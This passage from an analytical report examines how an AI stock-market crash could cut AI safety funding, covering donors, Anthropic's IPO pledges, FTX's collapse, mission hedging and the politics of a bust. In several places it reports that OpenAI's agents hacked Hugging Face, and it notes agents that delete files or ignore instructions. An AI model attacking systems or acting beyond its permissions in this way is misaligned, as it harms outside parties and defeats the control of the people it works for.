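| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn |
| Smaller funders | About $30 million | At least $50 million | Various, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt |

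Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, provides more than half of the total. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives slightly different figures for technical research, security and training new people: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million probably overstates its safety funding, since the program also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

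Most of these funders have ties to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Schmidt and Macroscopic, which then had a different name. The funders they back, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for nearly 80% of the money expected in 2026. Their current Anthropic holdings are mostly undisclosed. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Their spokesman wouldn't name the nonprofit.

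The OpenAI Foundation is the most exposed funder. Its 26% stake in OpenAI makes up most of its value, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*.

Government institutes depend much less on share prices. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million for research on making AI follow human intentions, though its partners include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt's foundation. A recession would reduce tax revenue, but the program costs the government so little that its survival would depend mainly on politics.

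The AI companies' own safety teams are harder to count, because their salaries and computing are part of larger research budgets.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) uses the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. This is only partly true of the money Redwood already has, since the Moskovitz fortune behind it began with Facebook. It fits the next wave of donations better. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

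### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three large promises of stock, none of them specifically for AI safety. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company matches each pledged share with one more, or with three for longer-serving staff. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings.

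| Promise | Value at $87.64 a share (November 23) | Value at half the listing price | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $35 billion | No timetable yet |
| Staff pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | $33 billion | Mostly by May 2027 |
| Founders' pledge | $118 billion | $56 billion | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The figures for the founders assume that each holds about 240 million shares, the number given in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A $1 change in the share price therefore changes the value of their pledge by about $1.3 billion, more than the bulletin expects Coefficient to give to AI safety in all of 2026. In October, before the listing, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the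 last private share price. A month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price.

If the shares collapsed before the spring, most employees could do nothing about it. Some already have cash, though. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares.

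The founders can also change their minds, since Anthropic's filing calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, AsiaOne, 2026). Charities for global health and animal welfare are hoping for the same money.

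Even so, the sums are very large compared with AI safety funding. If Anthropic's shares fell 90% below the listing price, the three promises would still be worth about $25 billion. A tenth of that would cover all donations to safety at the 2026 level for well over a year. The amount that goes to safety could therefore depend as much on which causes the donors choose as on the share price.

### How far funding could fall

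A simple formula combines the exposure of different funders:

fall in total funding = sum over funders of (share of funding × exposure × fall in value)

Exposure is the fraction of a funder's wealth in AI or technology shares, and the fall in value is how much those shares drop. In the table, only the shares of funding come from the bulletin. The exposures and falls in value are assumptions chosen to represent a severe bust. The result also assumes that donors give a constant fraction of their wealth.

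| Funder | Share of 2026 funding | Exposure | Fall in value | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 56% | 60% | 50% | –16.9 points |
| Longview Philanthropy | 20% | 60% | 50% | –5.9 points |
| OpenAI Foundation | 14% | 95% | 70% | –9.3 points |
| Macroscopic | 6% | 70% | 70% | –2.8 points |
| All others | 4% | 50% | 50% | –1.1 points |
| Total | 100% | | | –36% |

Safety funding would drop from $1.78 billion to about $1.14 billion, still twice the 2025 level. It would have to fall 69% to return to the 2025 level. A bust in 2027 would mostly take away money that safety groups have just begun to receive or are still waiting for.

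The cut would also be gradual. According to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of tax filings, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024 and spent $377 million that year. If those assets halved, they could still pay Coefficient's $1 billion a year for AI safety for almost four years, provided the foundation paid for nothing else. Many grants last several years. Coefficient's staff have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

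Multi-year grants protect the organizations that have them at the expense of those that don't. If donors had already promised half of the money they planned to give next year and total giving fell 36% short of that plan, new grants would have to fall by 72%. A researcher who left an AI company that year to start a nonprofit would find very little money.

Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to expand now, partly to use the expected new donations well. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Expanding early is reasonable because organizations need time to hire and plan. But a safety group that hires for donations it hasn't received takes a risk similar to the one Symbolics took in 1986, when it signed ten-year leases for growth that never came.

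A bust would make some safety work cheaper, offsetting part of the lost funding. Coefficient's grants now include large sums for computing and for salaries competitive with those at AI companies. If both costs fell by 20%, then 64% of the money would buy 80% as much work.

### The collapse of FTX

Safety groups have already lost a major donor in a financial crash. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the Future Fund to reduce long-term risks to humanity, including those from AI. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed more than $160 million.

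FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, after it failed to return customers' deposits. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs because they expected the money.

Grantees who had already received their money were also at risk, because a bankrupt company's lawyers can try to recover its recent gifts. Effective Ventures, the parent of several charities in the effective altruism movement, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's lawyers also looked into $6.5 million given to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

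Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but its own resources were shrinking too. In 2022, Meta's shares fell 64%, and Open Philanthropy cut a planned donation to global health charities from $500 million to $350 million. Meta's shares then almost tripled in 2023. By 2025, Coefficient's AI safety commitments were more than twice what the Future Fund had committed to all its causes.

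Rising technology shares helped safety funding recover after FTX collapsed. In an AI bust those shares would probably be falling, so groups that lost one donor would find their other donors poorer too. However, most of FTX's gifts stopped within days because the company had misused its customers' money. Honest donors whose shares lost half their value would still have money to give, and nobody could normally demand their past gifts back.

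Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned in 2024 that safety donors' wealth moved with AI stocks. He told safety groups to plan for a crash, though he expected it to tighten funding less than FTX's collapse had. Options prices at the time implied about a 15% chance that Nvidia would lose more than half its value within a year.

### Whether donors should sell

Some donors hold AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means owning assets that gain value when the problem a donor wants to solve gets worse, so that the donor has the most money when it is most useful.

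Suppose a donor has $100 million, thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and believes a dollar spent does three times as much good if progress is fast. AI shares would triple in value with fast progress and halve with slow progress, for an average gain of 75%. A mixed portfolio would gain 75% in either case. The table counts a dollar spent under slow progress as one unit of good.

| Investment | Good done if progress is fast | Good done if progress is slow | Average |
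|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 900 million | 50 million | 475 million |
| Mixed portfolio | 525 million | 175 million | 350 million |
| AI shares, if prices move the opposite way | 150 million | 300 million | 225 million |

AI shares work as a hedge for donors only if they rise when AI becomes more dangerous. In January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell because DeepSeek had released an impressive model. If AI companies kept improving their models while competition destroyed their profits, donors would have less money just when they needed more.

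There are other reasons to sell early. Coefficient argues that money given today is worth more than the same money in two years, since new organizations take time to build. Future donations from Anthropic's staff would strengthen this argument, because they could make each later dollar less valuable. Selling also removes a conflict of interest, since Moskovitz wants Anthropic and its competitors to slow down, which could well reduce the value of the stake he gave away. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asks job applicants how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety's sake and its stock fell to zero, an outcome that would also wipe out the pledges.

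But selling too early can cost a donor a great deal. FTX bought a stake in Anthropic for $500 million, and its bankruptcy managers sold the stake for about $1.3 billion in 2024, when investors valued Anthropic at less than $20 billion. Anthropic later listed at about $1.5 trillion, though new shares have diluted the early investors' holdings. Todd estimated in 2024 that if AI transformed the economy, even a donor who held the whole stock market could miss more than 90% of the gains from AI.

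A donor who has promised grants can sell enough stock to pay for several years of them and keep the rest. The donor gives up some of the gains from a long boom, but the grantees wouldn't have to lay off researchers because of one bad year in the stock market.

### Whether companies would cut safety first

Companies have cut this kind of work in earlier downturns. Twitter laid off most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. In March 2023, while cutting 10,000 jobs, Microsoft laid off a team that helped product designers apply its responsible AI principles, but kept the central office that wrote them. Both teams worked mainly on problems such as bias, not on losing control of AI, so the layoffs are imperfect precedents.

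OpenAI promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20% of the computing power the company had secured at the time. It dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year later, while its business was growing quickly. A company can evidently drop safety work without being short of money, so shortages in a bust are only part of the danger to that work.

Some safety work helps sell products. A bank won't use an agent that deletes its files or ignores instructions, so AI companies have a commercial reason to keep the people who prevent this. Research on dangers that only future models would pose brings in no revenue soon and uses chips that could serve paying customers, so it would probably be among the first things cut. Independent groups could hire some of the laid-off researchers if donors could still afford to fund them. Coefficient says that good projects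 now outnumber the people available to work on them.

### Whether the world would need less safety work

Todd thought a crash would have one consolation, because slower AI progress would give people more time to make AI safe. The amount of extra time depends on the kind of bust. By the rough estimates above, a freeze in spending on computing could cut the pace of AI progress to about a third. If safety funding also fell by 36%, researchers would have 1.9 times as much money per unit of AI progress as before. If share prices fell and safety funding dropped by the same 36%, but the hyperscalers kept building, researchers would have only 0.64 times as much.

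The comparison leaves out AI systems already in use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with existing technology, and companies would keep using such agents after a bust. They might even supervise them less to save money.

### The politics of a crash

Todd also expected a crash to damage the reputation of people who warn about AI. The public might dismiss them as alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and new laws would be harder to pass for some years. He thought this reaction would be irrational. A 50% fall in AI stocks might push his forecast of transformative AI back by a couple of years, but it would hardly change how much he thought the world should spend on safety.

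Leicht shares this worry. AI policy experts earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than politicians expected, and a crash would look like proof that they were wrong. Laws against catastrophic risks would suffer most, since they depend on politicians believing that AI will become very powerful. He also fears that politicians on both the left and the right would use the moment for crude attacks on the whole technology. He advises experts who made bold forecasts to keep quiet for a while, because publicly explaining that they never ruled out a crash would only remind people of those forecasts.

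Remmelt Ellen, an activist who wants to restrict AI companies, sees the same public anger as an opportunity. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, written when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, he argues that a crash would leave AI executives short of money and political influence while journalists turned against them. He agrees that people would ridicule talk of powerful AI, so he thinks campaigners should work with artists, environmentalists, privacy groups and others who already oppose AI companies for their own reasons, and should start organizing before the crash.

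One commenter pointed out that Ellen didn't say what people should do, and he promised a plan later. Another argued that a slowdown would mostly hurt cloud companies, while cheap computing might leave AI developers about as well off as before. Ellen accepted this but also worried that researchers with cheap chips and less pressure to release products might invent more efficient kinds of AI. A third thought that bigger companies would buy the failed ones, people would keep using AI, and only investors would be outraged. Ellen replied that the failure of one leading company would probably spread to others, because they all rely on investors believing in future profits.

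Ellen is probably wrong that a crash would weaken the whole industry, because Google and Meta would still have large profits to spend on lobbying. Leicht's advice to lie low is less convincing now than when he gave it, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Warnings about AI relied more on forecasts then. Experts can now also point to actual events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which would remain evidence even if Nvidia's share price fell.

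The telecommunications crash gives some reason to prepare early. WorldCom admitted its accounting fraud in June 2002, and by the end of July Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the strictest American law on company accounts in decades. Congress acted that quickly because both houses were already working on bills. But the law protected investors from false accounts, the harm everyone had just seen. After an AI crash, Congress might similarly focus on data center loans and not on the models.
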